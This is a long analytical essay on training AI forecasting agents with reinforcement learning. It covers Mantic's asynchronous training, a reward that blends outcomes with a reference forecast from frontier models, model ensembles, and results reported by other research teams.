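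Tinker's own documentation, Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, is more cautious. It describes asynchronous training as an experimental feature suited to long and uneven attempts, and warns that old data can badly degrade a model or make training collapse. Tinker discards attempts older than a limit the user sets, measured in training steps, and the guide suggests starting with a limit below five. It also recommends tracking the KL divergence, which measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from those of the model that made the attempts. Thinking Machines has found that training is stable when this stays below 0.01.

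An age limit on attempts could make a research agent learn mainly from quick searches. If the trainer updates the weights every two minutes and discards attempts more than four updates old, any attempt that takes longer than about ten minutes will never count, however good its forecast. The longest attempts are likely to involve the most research. A user can avoid this problem by allowing older attempts, at some risk to stability.

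Tinker also has an option that never trains on old attempts. The trainer starts calculating the update as soon as the first attempts finish, but it changes the weights only after all of them have finished. This saves less time because the slowest attempt still holds up the next batch.

### What StableReinforce might do

Thinking Machines Lab credits the speed-up to asynchronous training "with StableReinforce". An algorithm of that name comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, who designed it to train a model that judges which of two answers is better. Mantic may be using their algorithm, a modified version, or a different method with the same name. The published version makes three changes to standard methods:

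- It limits extreme probability ratios. If a token's log probability was −10 under the old model and is −0.1 under the new one, the ratio is about 20,000. Standard methods have a safeguard against large ratios, but it doesn't work when the advantage is negative, so this one token could swamp everything else in the update. StableReinforce keeps the ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000.
- It ignores outliers. The algorithm divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch and sets any that are more than three standard deviations from the average to zero. In a batch with 255 right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer would otherwise have an advantage of about −16.
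- It adds a reward for consistency. Another model checks whether the reasoning in an attempt supports its final answer.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training collapsed after about 150 steps with an earlier algorithm, Reinforce++, but stayed stable with StableReinforce. Limiting the ratios is particularly useful in asynchronous training, because they can drift further from 1 as the attempts get older.

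StableReinforce divides rewards by one standard deviation for the whole batch, unlike the practice that Mantic avoided in March. This scales the rewards for every question equally, so it largely preserves the incentive to state the true probability.

Ignoring extreme penalties as outliers may be worthwhile when a model judges answers as right or wrong, but it is more of a problem for a forecaster. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and one attempt puts it at 0.1% while another says 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0.1% forecast has the better log score by 0.05 nats (the unit for scores that use natural logarithms). If it does happen, the 0.1% forecast is worse by 3.9 nats. On average it scores 0.15 nats worse, as it should. But if the algorithm throws out the rare large loss as an outlier, only the small gains remain, and training favors the overconfident forecast. If Mantic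 did use the published algorithm, it would have had good reason to loosen or remove this filter.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier project, trained a forecaster on more than 100,000 events in sequence. It used other methods to keep training stable, including limiting the length of attempts, filtering out gibberish and stopping training early.

### How luck distorts the reward

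Even a perfectly stable algorithm has to learn from outcomes that are partly luck. Take again the two forecasters who say 70% and 90% about events with a 70% chance. Under the log score, the 90% forecast wins by ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 nats in the seven cases out of ten when the event happens, and loses by ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 nats when it doesn't. Its average lead is

0.7 × 0.251 − 0.3 × 1.099 = −0.154 nats.

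The standard deviation of the lead is 0.62 nats, four times the average, so it takes about 65 independent questions for the average to reach twice its standard error.

Numerical questions have the same problem. Suppose the true distribution is a bell curve, and an overconfident forecaster submits a curve with the right centre but half the width. The narrow curve scores higher than the true one when the outcome lands near the centre, which happens about half the time, but its average score is 0.81 nats lower.

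Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a simulation of 250 possible outcomes. An overconfident distribution scored higher than the true one 60% of the time, yet the true distribution scored 1.16 nats higher on average. In the other 40% of cases, the overconfident distribution must therefore have scored at least 1.16/0.4 = 2.9 nats lower on average, which means it typically gave the outcome less than an eighteenth of the probability density that the true distribution did.

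Luck in how events turn out may be one reason scores fluctuate during training. When Thinking Machines ran its forecasting recipe with the model GLM-5.3, the validation reward was as uneven as with Qwen3.8-27B. The reward rose from 0.795 to 0.825 in 16 steps, fell to 0.806 by step 48, and ended at 0.848.

The LessWrong essay *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* argues that the noise is a solved problem. A language model learning to predict the next word is sometimes penalized for an excellent prediction because the writer made a typo. Developers make smaller updates as training goes on, so that these errors average out. The comparison is fair but limited, because ordinary language-model training gets a new outcome from every token of an enormous text, while a forecasting question provides only one outcome, however many times the model attempts it. Mantic had 45,000 questions, each requiring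 expensive research, so it had a strong reason to get more information from each one.

### Adding a reference forecast to the reward

Mantic's solution was to score each attempt partly on the outcome and partly on its agreement with a reference forecast. To produce the reference, it ran an ensemble of frontier models on the same question through its own harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Translated into symbols from Thinking Machines Lab's description, the reward is

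reward = λ ln p(y) + (1 − λ) Σ q(x) ln p(x)

Here p is the agent's forecast, y is the actual outcome, q(x) is the probability that the reference forecast gives to each possible outcome x, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. The sum is the agent's expected log score if the outcome were drawn from the reference forecast, so it doesn't depend on y.

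To see what this reward teaches, let t(x) be the true probability of each outcome. Averaged over real outcomes, the reward is

λ Σ t(x) ln p(x) + (1 − λ) Σ q(x) ln p(x) = Σ [λt(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)] ln p(x).

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected log score, except that the mixture in square brackets has replaced the true probabilities. Since the log score is strictly proper, the agent does best by forecasting that mixture:

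p(x) = λt(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

With λ = 1, the agent is trained toward the true probability, but its reward carries all the noise of the outcomes. Lowering λ shrinks the random part of the reward in proportion, but the agent then copies a fraction 1 − λ of the error in the frontier models' reference forecast. With λ = 0, the outcomes add no noise, and the agent only learns to imitate the frontier models.

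For the earlier event with a 70% chance, the table shows how much higher a forecast of 90% scores than a forecast of 70%, in nats. It uses λ = 0.5 only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reward | Forecast that does best | Lead of 90% over 70% after a yes | Lead after a no | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 70% | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| Half outcome, half reference of 60% | 65% | −0.02 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
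| Half outcome, half reference of 70% | 70% | +0.05 | −0.63 | −0.15 |
| Half outcome, half reference of 90% | 80% | +0.18 | −0.49 | −0.02 |

With a reference of 60%, the overconfident forecast gets a lower reward even when the event happens, so a lucky outcome no longer reinforces overconfidence. With a reference of 70%, which is exactly right, the 90% forecast still gets a slightly higher reward if the event happens. In all three mixed rewards, the difference between a yes and a no is half as large as with the outcome alone.

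The last row shows the drawback when the reference is itself overconfident, at 90%. Training then rewards 70% and 90% almost equally, and pulls the agent towards 80%. That is still better than the reference. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 80% loses 0.03 nats on average compared with the best possible forecast, while 90% loses 0.15. Halving the error reduces the penalty by more than half because log scores penalise large errors disproportionately. As long as λ is above 0, an agent that reaches the mixture will be more accurate than an imperfect reference.

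A reference could also help an agent learn to search. If an attempt misses an important article that the frontier models found, its forecast will probably be further from theirs, and it will lose some reward even if the forecast happens to turn out well. The outcome alone gives much weaker evidence that the search was poor.

But when the agent finds something that the frontier models missed, the reference reduces the reward for using it. Suppose the reference is 40%, and in one attempt the agent finds a government notice that makes the event nearly certain, so it answers 95%. The event happens. With λ at 0.5, the agent gets a reward of −0.93. If it had missed the notice and answered 40%, it would have gotten −0.79, and an answer of 70% would have gotten −0.61, the best of the three. The 95% answer earns more than the 40% answer only if λ is above about 0.57. A low λ therefore teaches the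 agent to hedge when its research is better than the frontier models', which is when its forecasts would be most valuable.

The mixed reward also addresses the outlier problem that StableReinforce might cause. If the reference gives a rare event a 5% probability, an attempt that answers 0.1% loses some reward whether or not the event happens. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn the danger of false certainty solely from the rare forecasts that turn out badly wrong.

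Mantic's references may be flawed, because some of the frontier models may have had knowledge cutoffs after the training questions resolved. If a reference was based on knowledge of the answer, it would be close to the actual outcome. Scoring against it would then mostly duplicate the outcome score, including the luck that the reference was supposed to remove.

The reference may also explain how Mantic could use the log score even though it had found in March that the Brier score was more stable. The log score is even more volatile for numerical questions, because a narrow distribution can earn a very high or very low score. Mixing in an expected score halves those swings if λ is 0.5 and shrinks them further if λ is lower.

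### Accuracy and cost

The trained agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons, and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. To measure accuracy, Thinking Machines Lab compared their average log scores on the 200 numerical test questions, which Mantic had kept out of training.

Two hundred questions are enough to show that the agent isn't far behind, but not that the two are equal. If the gap between their log scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about ±0.14 nats. A forecaster with otherwise perfect bell curves would lose about that much by making them all 28% too narrow. A smaller standard deviation would narrow the interval, but related questions would widen it.

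Results from Metaculus confirm that small differences are hard to detect. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of Pro Forecasters led a team of bots by 0.26 head-to-head points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. These numbers imply a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.03 nats, so either team would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach statistical significance.

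The short window after the model's cutoff also limits the test to forecasts of ten weeks or less. An agent could match Fable 5.2 on next month's figures and still be worse than it at forecasting a year ahead, where recent data help less and judgment matters more.

Mantic presumably ran Fable 5.2 through its own harness, as it did with the frontier models behind the reference forecasts. That would be the fairest way to compare the models themselves, since both would have the same data and tools. But Inkling 2 Small had trained for thousands of attempts with those tools and that answer format, while Fable 5.2 was using them for the first time. Fable 5.2 might do better with a harness designed for it, or at a higher effort setting, which would also cost more. The result is therefore strong evidence that Mantic can replace an expensive model with a cheap one in its own system, but weaker evidence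 that Inkling 2 Small forecasts as well as Fable 5.2 can.

The result is less surprising given that Mantic rewarded the agent partly for agreeing with an ensemble of frontier models. If the training works, the agent should forecast roughly as they do. The training does let Mantic use one cheap model in place of several expensive ones.

Cost per forecast normally means the cost of running a finished model, so the factor of fifteen probably leaves out the training run, the databases and the reference forecasts. If Mantic produced the reference forecasts by running four models as costly as Fable 5.2 on each of the 45,000 questions, it paid for the equivalent of 180,000 Fable forecasts. Each forecast by the agent saves fourteen fifteenths of the price of a Fable forecast, so the agent would have to make about 193,000 forecasts to recover that expense.

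Training such an agent would be a waste of money for a company that makes a few hundred forecasts a year, but Mantic plans to make far more. Its demonstration for the S&P 500 alone took 100,000 forecasts. The ratio will also change as prices do. Thinking Machines has cut Tinker's prices as the service became more efficient, and the planned release of Inkling 2 Small's weights under an open licence would let Mantic look for a cheaper place to run the model. But Anthropic could also lower the price of Fable 5.2 or replace it with a cheaper model that forecasts just as well, and Mantic would then have to train a new agent to keep its advantage.

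## Combining forecasts from several models

In its March tests, Mantic got its best scores by averaging the forecasts of several models. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 comes from the spread of the forecasts, since each is 0.15 away from the average and 0.15² = 0.0225. For any set of forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and outcome y,

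(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

This follows because, for any set of numbers, the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. Here the numbers are the errors pᵢ − y. Since variance can't be negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

The ensemble can still score worse than its best member, as it does here. On a single yes/no question it can never score better, because every forecast misses in the same direction. But if the two models swap forecasts on the next question and that event also happens, each model averages 0.085 over the two questions, while the ensemble averages 0.0625 and beats both.

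Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that this identity doesn't prove that a more diverse crowd is more accurate. If the two models had forecast 50% and 100%, the spread and their average error would have grown by the same amount, so the ensemble would still have scored 0.0625. Diversity helps only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the average error.

The log score has no such simple formula, but the average forecast still never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average. In the first example, it scores 58.5 baseline points, while the two models average 55.6.

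### Models that make the same mistakes

The simplest ensemble is the average of several runs of one model. If the runs are independent, averaging two gives half of the largest possible gain, five gives 80% and ten gives 90%. *AIA Forecaster* reports that averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved it from 0.1517 to 0.1417. The identity implies that those ten runs typically differed from their average by about ten percentage points. Averaging more runs can't remove errors that all the runs share.

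Different models share many errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If k models are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have correlation r, then

ensemble's Brier score = one model's Brier score × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For three models with r = 0.77, the factor is 0.85, an improvement of 15%. Adding more models could not raise the improvement above 23%.

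This overstates how alike the models are, because part of every error is luck in the outcome. When an event with a 30% chance happens, all good forecasters miss by about 70 percentage points, so their errors look highly correlated even if they reasoned differently. But combining forecasts can't remove that luck, so the estimate of the gain still holds.

Including a weak model can also make an ensemble less accurate than its best member. With the same correlation, an equal average of two models beats the better one only if the weaker one's Brier score is less than about 27% higher. This may be why every ensemble in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about new ventures, ranked the ventures less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. The ensembles included one that combined the top three models and one that combined all 20.

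*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment, reported a similar result. The researchers gave 12 language models 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median forecasts of a human crowd drawn from 925 people. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper became known for showing that a crowd of models could rival a crowd of people.

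With only 31 questions, though, the test had little chance of finding a difference. The two crowds passed a test of equivalence, but it allowed a gap of up to 0.081, which is more than the 0.05 by which the models' crowd beat forecasting 50% every time. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. The models also shared a bias towards yes that averaging couldn't remove. Their mean forecast was 57%, while 45% of the questions resolved yes. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch complained that this paper and others hadn't communicated their results carefully enough. It also disclosed that cheap superhuman forecasting would make much of its own work obsolete.

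### Mantic's best team

Mantic expanded its March analysis into a workshop paper, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026). It compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. Every model read the same stored research and answered each question three times. The paper reports 113 test questions, so the fine-tuned model's own score is less certain than it would be with the roughly 200 the tournament could have supplied.

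To measure how similar two models are, Mantic used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two forecasts a and b with their midpoint m:

JS(a, b) = ½D(a, m) + ½D(b, m), where D(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)).

Identical forecasts have a divergence of 0, and the maximum is 0.69. Forecasts of 60% and 90% have a divergence of 0.063. Like the log score, the measure is more sensitive near the extremes, so the divergence between 1% and 10% is over five times that between 46% and 55%.

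Mantic averaged this over the test questions to find each model's distance from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to it, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further away but about as accurate as the others. Their accuracy matters because a model that answered at random would also be far from Gemini.

Mantic then tried every way of dividing five samples among the five models, with at most three from any one model. That gives 101 possible teams. To measure how replaceable each member of the best team was, it removed the model, searched for the best team without it, and recorded the drop in baseline score:

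| Model | Samples in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, although it was only the third most accurate on its own. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each look dispensable because either can replace the other, so removing both would probably reduce accuracy more than removing just one.

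Mantic also looked for the best weights for combinations of three models. When the fine-tuned model was combined with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, it got 56% of the weight, Gemini got 26% and GPT-5 got 18%. When Grok 4 replaced GPT-5, the fine-tuned model got 48%, and Gemini and Grok got 26% each. These percentages are only approximate, because Mantic searched in steps of about five percentage points.

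Combining only Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. That is much more than the 0.6 points in the table, presumably because Grok 4 provides much of the same diversity when it is available. So the fine-tuned model is most valuable to a team without Grok 4.

### Weights chosen on the test questions

Mantic chose the best team using the same 113 questions it used to score them, so the winner of 101 noisy comparisons probably has too high a score. The replaceability figures have the same problem. They can't be negative, because removing a model from the search can never produce a better team than the original winner. A model can therefore appear to contribute even if it would make no difference on new questions.

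Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows how much chance could matter. Moving a correct forecast from 60% to 64% adds about 9 baseline points on that question. If the scores of two similar teams typically differ by 10 points per question, the standard error of the average difference over 113 questions is 10/√113 = 0.94 points. Grok 4's 1.7 points would then be less than two standard errors from zero, and the fine-tuned model's 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. Aitchison and colleagues consider the ranking robust and the sizes only indicative, but on this estimate even the order of the top two is uncertain.

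The scoring also slightly favors diverse teams. According to the paper's formulas, a model's "sample" is the average of its three answers, so the winning five-sample team combines twelve forecasts, while a team of two models combines six. If the answers vary as much as the GPT-5.1 runs did, the larger team gains very roughly a quarter of a point from this.

The research that all the models read may also have included information from after the prediction date. The paper describes the research as information available at prediction time, but also gives the cutoff for sources as each question's *resolution* date. One test question asked whether Haley Stevens would announce a Senate run before 1 May 2025. It resolved yes, with a listed resolution date of 1 May, so a source from before that date could have reported the announcement. If the research included such reports, they would have made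 the models look more alike.

*AIA Forecaster* shows how much the choice of questions can affect the benefit of combining forecasts. Its team combined their system's forecasts with market prices, using the weights that gave the best Brier score. On the questions used to choose the weights, the mixture can't do worse than the system alone, because the system could be given all the weight. But when the team scored each question with weights fitted on the others, the mixture scored 0.079 on one benchmark, worse than the system's 0.075. On a benchmark of more heavily traded markets, the mixture scored 0.106, better than both the system (0.126) and the market (0.111).

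### Weights tested on other questions

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closest to the test that Mantic's analysis lacks, in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the forecasters in a group had answered the same questions. In each group, they took pairs of forecasters that were both weaker than the group's best. They used half of the questions to fit weights for combining each pair's forecasts, then scored the combined forecasts on the other half.

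In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best forecaster. This overstates the benefit of combining, because they picked out the successful pairs by their test scores. Across all 1,121 pairs, only 28% matched or beat the best forecaster, and only 6% did with equal weights. But the weighted forecast was at least as good as both of the pair's own members in 96% of cases, and the equal average was in 66%. Larger teams added little, with successes in 12 groups for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

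These weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can also correct forecasts that are too high overall. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single forecasters generally wouldn't explain the gains.

Douven fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. The weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain average. But the models had no access to search, and forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. Much of the gain may come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights, although with 15 models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The weights had almost no relationship with accuracy. This pattern fits Mantic's account of Grok 4.

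### Alternatives to a plain average

Averaged forecasts are often too close to 50%. If several forecasters each have different evidence for an event, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. *AIA Forecaster* therefore multiplies the log odds of its average by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had given. Mantic's ensemble doesn't make this adjustment, but it limits every forecast to between 5% and 95%, so no forecast can score below −332 points.

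A language model can also be used to settle disagreements between the forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervisor model that ran extra searches on disputed points scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a similar method did worse than the average on that paper's questions.

Ensembles also cost more, since every question needs several forecasts. In *Allocation, Not Volume*, Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues tested a system that does extra work only when a cheap first forecast is uncertain. On 228 questions, it picked the right answer 80.7% of the time at $0.18 per question, while an ensemble was right 78.1% of the time at $0.90. The difference in accuracy is six questions and could be luck, but the system cost 80% less.

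According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners of Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament combined forecasts, and the maker of a leading open-source bot independently added Grok because its forecasts differed from those of other models. Mantic hadn't used its four-model ensemble in a live tournament as of that review, which covers analyses up to May 2026.

Mantic's November training run rewarded agreement with an ensemble of frontier models, which could make the new agent less useful in such an ensemble. Thinking Machines Lab described the March model as decorrelated from the frontier models, but its November post doesn't report how similar the new agent's forecasts are to those models' forecasts.

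## What other teams found when they trained forecasters

Mantic could have spent its training budget on better research or prompts instead. Ye and colleagues come closest to testing that choice, because they tried both approaches on the same model, GLM-4.5-Air.

For the prompting approach, they used BLF, a harness that has the model keep an explicit statement of its beliefs while it searches. For training, they used their own method, AlphaBet, in which the model researches 1,028 Polymarket events itself and is rewarded based on its Brier score. They also tried the training method behind OpenForecaster, a model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). That method puts articles in the prompt beforehand, much as Mantic did in March.

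The table gives Brier scores on two sets of later questions. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, so the scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Version | Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | FutureX (343 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, unchanged | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| With the BLF harness | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| With OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| With AlphaBet training, one forecast date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
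| With AlphaBet training, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, for comparison | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The best trained version beat the harness on both sets, but the 95% intervals overlap, and the team that ran the comparison had designed the winning method. The team didn't try the trained model inside the harness, a combination that might have done better than either alone.

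OpenForecaster training made the model worse on Forecast-Dojo, probably because it weakened the model's research. The model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast afterward, down from 12.4. This problem wouldn't have affected Mantic's March system, where separate agents did the research.

When Ye and colleagues gave both models the same articles, training improved the score by about 0.06. Research improved the untrained model's score by about 0.10, from 0.801 with no articles to 0.702 with the ones it had found earlier. The trained model scored 0.642 with those articles and 0.628 with ones it had found itself, so training it to search improved its score by only 0.014. A developer without a research system would therefore do better to build one first. Most of the benefit of training in this study came from learning to forecast from supplied articles, the step that Mantic trained in March.

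### Small trained models against large untrained ones

Earlier teams mostly tested whether a small trained model could match a much larger one. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, giving it news headlines from before each forecast date. A second run added 100,000 generated questions. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, for which lower is better. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the best version scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

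The best version combined seven forecasts per question, so not all of its improvement came from training. A version trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199 without combining forecasts, an improvement of 0.016.

In a simulation, the ensemble made $52 by betting one share on every question, while o1 made $39. A model can be less accurate than the market and still profit if it tends to be on the right side of the price when the two disagree. Judging by the market's Brier score, luck moves the result of a single bet by about 39 cents and the total over 1,265 independent bets by about $14. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole $52, but it could easily explain the $13 lead over o1.

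Chandak and colleagues trained an even smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, mostly on open-ended questions. For example, the model has to name who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 and give a probability for its answer. A language model wrote about 745,000 such questions from news articles, and 52,183 remained after filtering.

Training on uncurated questions made the model worse, probably because many of them gave away the answer. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word, so the model could score well by copying. Removing the giveaways was enough to make training help, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the giveaways removed.

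When the reward was only a form of Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a right answer scored only about 0.10 out of a possible 1 if the model had given it a 5% probability. Adding a bonus of 1 for any right answer cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so exaggerating confidence still doesn't raise the expected reward.

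The result, OpenForecaster 8B, had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The open-ended test questions came from different newspapers than the training questions but were written by a similar process, which probably favored the trained model. In a separate experiment, training only on open-ended questions didn't improve yes/no forecasts, and training only on yes/no questions barely improved open-ended ones. Mantic's switch from yes/no to numerical questions may therefore have made its November agent better at numerical questions without making it much better at yes/no ones.

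The training questions cost $2,200 to produce. The final run took about 1,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, and the whole project, including experiments, took about 20,000 hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the processor time cost about $2,500 for the final run and $50,000 for the whole project, so a budget that covered only the final run would be far too small.

### How much one outcome can teach

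Researchers disagree about how much luck in the outcomes limits this kind of training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main obstacles, because there may be too few similar events for the luck to average out. The paper also points out that a model can earn a good reward on a yes/no question without reasoning well. It suggests extra rewards and subquestions as remedies.

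In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how luck affects training. He trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first copy earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. For the second, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage probability, tossed a coin weighted to match, and rewarded the model for being close to 0 or 100 depending on the toss. The third was rewarded only for correct formatting. After training, the first copy gave the right answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65% over repeated runs, so on average it learned nothing useful from the coin tosses.

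Levy therefore trained on market prices instead of outcomes, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Prices depend much less on luck. If an event has a true chance of 30% and the price is typically off by five points, the outcome's average squared error from the true chance is 84 times the price's. But the model also learns any mistakes that traders make consistently.

Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all improved, reaching average scores between −0.31 and −0.42, against −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score is a log score averaged over the market's probabilities, and higher is better. Claude was a weak baseline, since answering 50% every time would have scored −0.69. If the average market price was 10%, answering 10% every time would have scored about −0.33, roughly as well as the trained models. The thesis doesn't report that comparison. Levy suggests that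 all three sizes reached about the same level because the news summaries in their prompts contained too little information. The models might also have learned little more than how low the prices usually were.

Levy also tried training on real outcomes, with models of up to 14 billion parameters that could read old versions of Wikipedia. The models ended up predicting 50% for every question.

The way the rewards were scaled may have caused some of these failures, which weakens them as evidence against outcome-based training. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, the step that Mantic left out. In the coin-toss experiment, division would have pushed answers towards 0 or 100 and away from the right answer, so it may have caused much of the failure there. It is a weaker explanation for the models that settled on 50%.

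Levy has since trained a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, on real outcomes, with tools for searching dated sources and running code. Its Brier score on 100 later Metaculus questions kept improving over several thousand dollars' worth of training. Levy now agrees with those who think averaging over many questions deals with the luck in the outcomes, as it does in next-word prediction. But the model, the tools and the algorithm had all changed, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

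A rough calculation suggests why both sides are partly right. If a model forecasts 40% for events with a true chance of 30%, it takes about 150 independent questions before the benefit of halving that error is twice its standard error. If the model forecasts 32%, it takes about 3,700. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining error, so training can fix large, common mistakes quickly but needs far more data to fix small ones.

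The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this pattern. When Turtel and colleagues trained it on the Brier score, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to 5.7. It improved much less at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 75.1% of the time, up from 72.5% before training.

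Developers can also get more out of each outcome. The better version of AlphaBet forecasts each event from about four dates, with different evidence available on each. It scored 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, against 0.668 for the single-date version, although both learned from the same 1,028 outcomes and made the same number of attempts per update. The gain was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before a question closed, and smallest, at 0.017, for those made in the last three days.

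### Foresight v3 on ForecastBench

Lightning Rod Labs, which Benjamin Turtel founded, sells forecasting models trained on outcomes. According to Lightning Rod Labs (2026), its Foresight v3 ranked fourth on the ForecastBench leaderboard on 6 July 2026 while running on a single GPU. It scored 67.7 on the benchmark's Brier Index, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to Epoch AI. The superforecaster median was 69.3, and the company reported that the leaderboard showed no statistically significant gap.

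The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, only partly supports this claim. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but doesn't mention Foresight v3. The ranking changes daily, so Foresight v3 may have dropped by then, or the Institute may have named only some of the systems that qualified.

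Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show how much training contributed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, tournament entrants receive the current market forecast for questions taken from prediction markets, so a model can do well on those questions by staying close to the market. Entering the same model before training, with the same research and prompts, would help show how much training added. The leading system, from Cassi, relied on a multi-stage research process and an ensemble, so a system that put heavy effort into research did at least as well.

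### What bot makers report

An experiment by one bot maker in autumn 2025 shows how training can disappoint on a small budget. The maker fine-tuned OpenAI's o4-mini on 979 examples drawn from 344 questions, at a cost of $1,670 and about 35 hours of work. The reward was 60% for accuracy and 40% for the quality of the reasoning. The trained bot then competed in a Metaculus tournament against a simpler bot that used o4-mini without the training:

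| Average baseline score | Trained bot | Untrained bot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 numerical questions | +14.59 | +9.25 |
| 26 binary questions | −0.70 | +2.40 |
| All 35 questions | +3.23 | +4.16 |

There were too few questions to conclude much. One miss accounted for most of the trained bot's deficit on binary questions. The question was whether the Metaculus community's forecast about a tax-credit rule would rise above 5.7%. The bot found that law firms agreed the rule was already law, and answered 74%. But other forecasters didn't raise their forecasts in time, so the untrained bot's answer of 15% was much closer.

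The trained bot also had a more complicated design than its rival. It used three teams of researchers and forecasters with an aggregator, while the rival took the median of five forecasts. Either the training or the design could have caused the difference in their results. The maker concluded that the time would have been better spent testing research and prompting strategies on past questions. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

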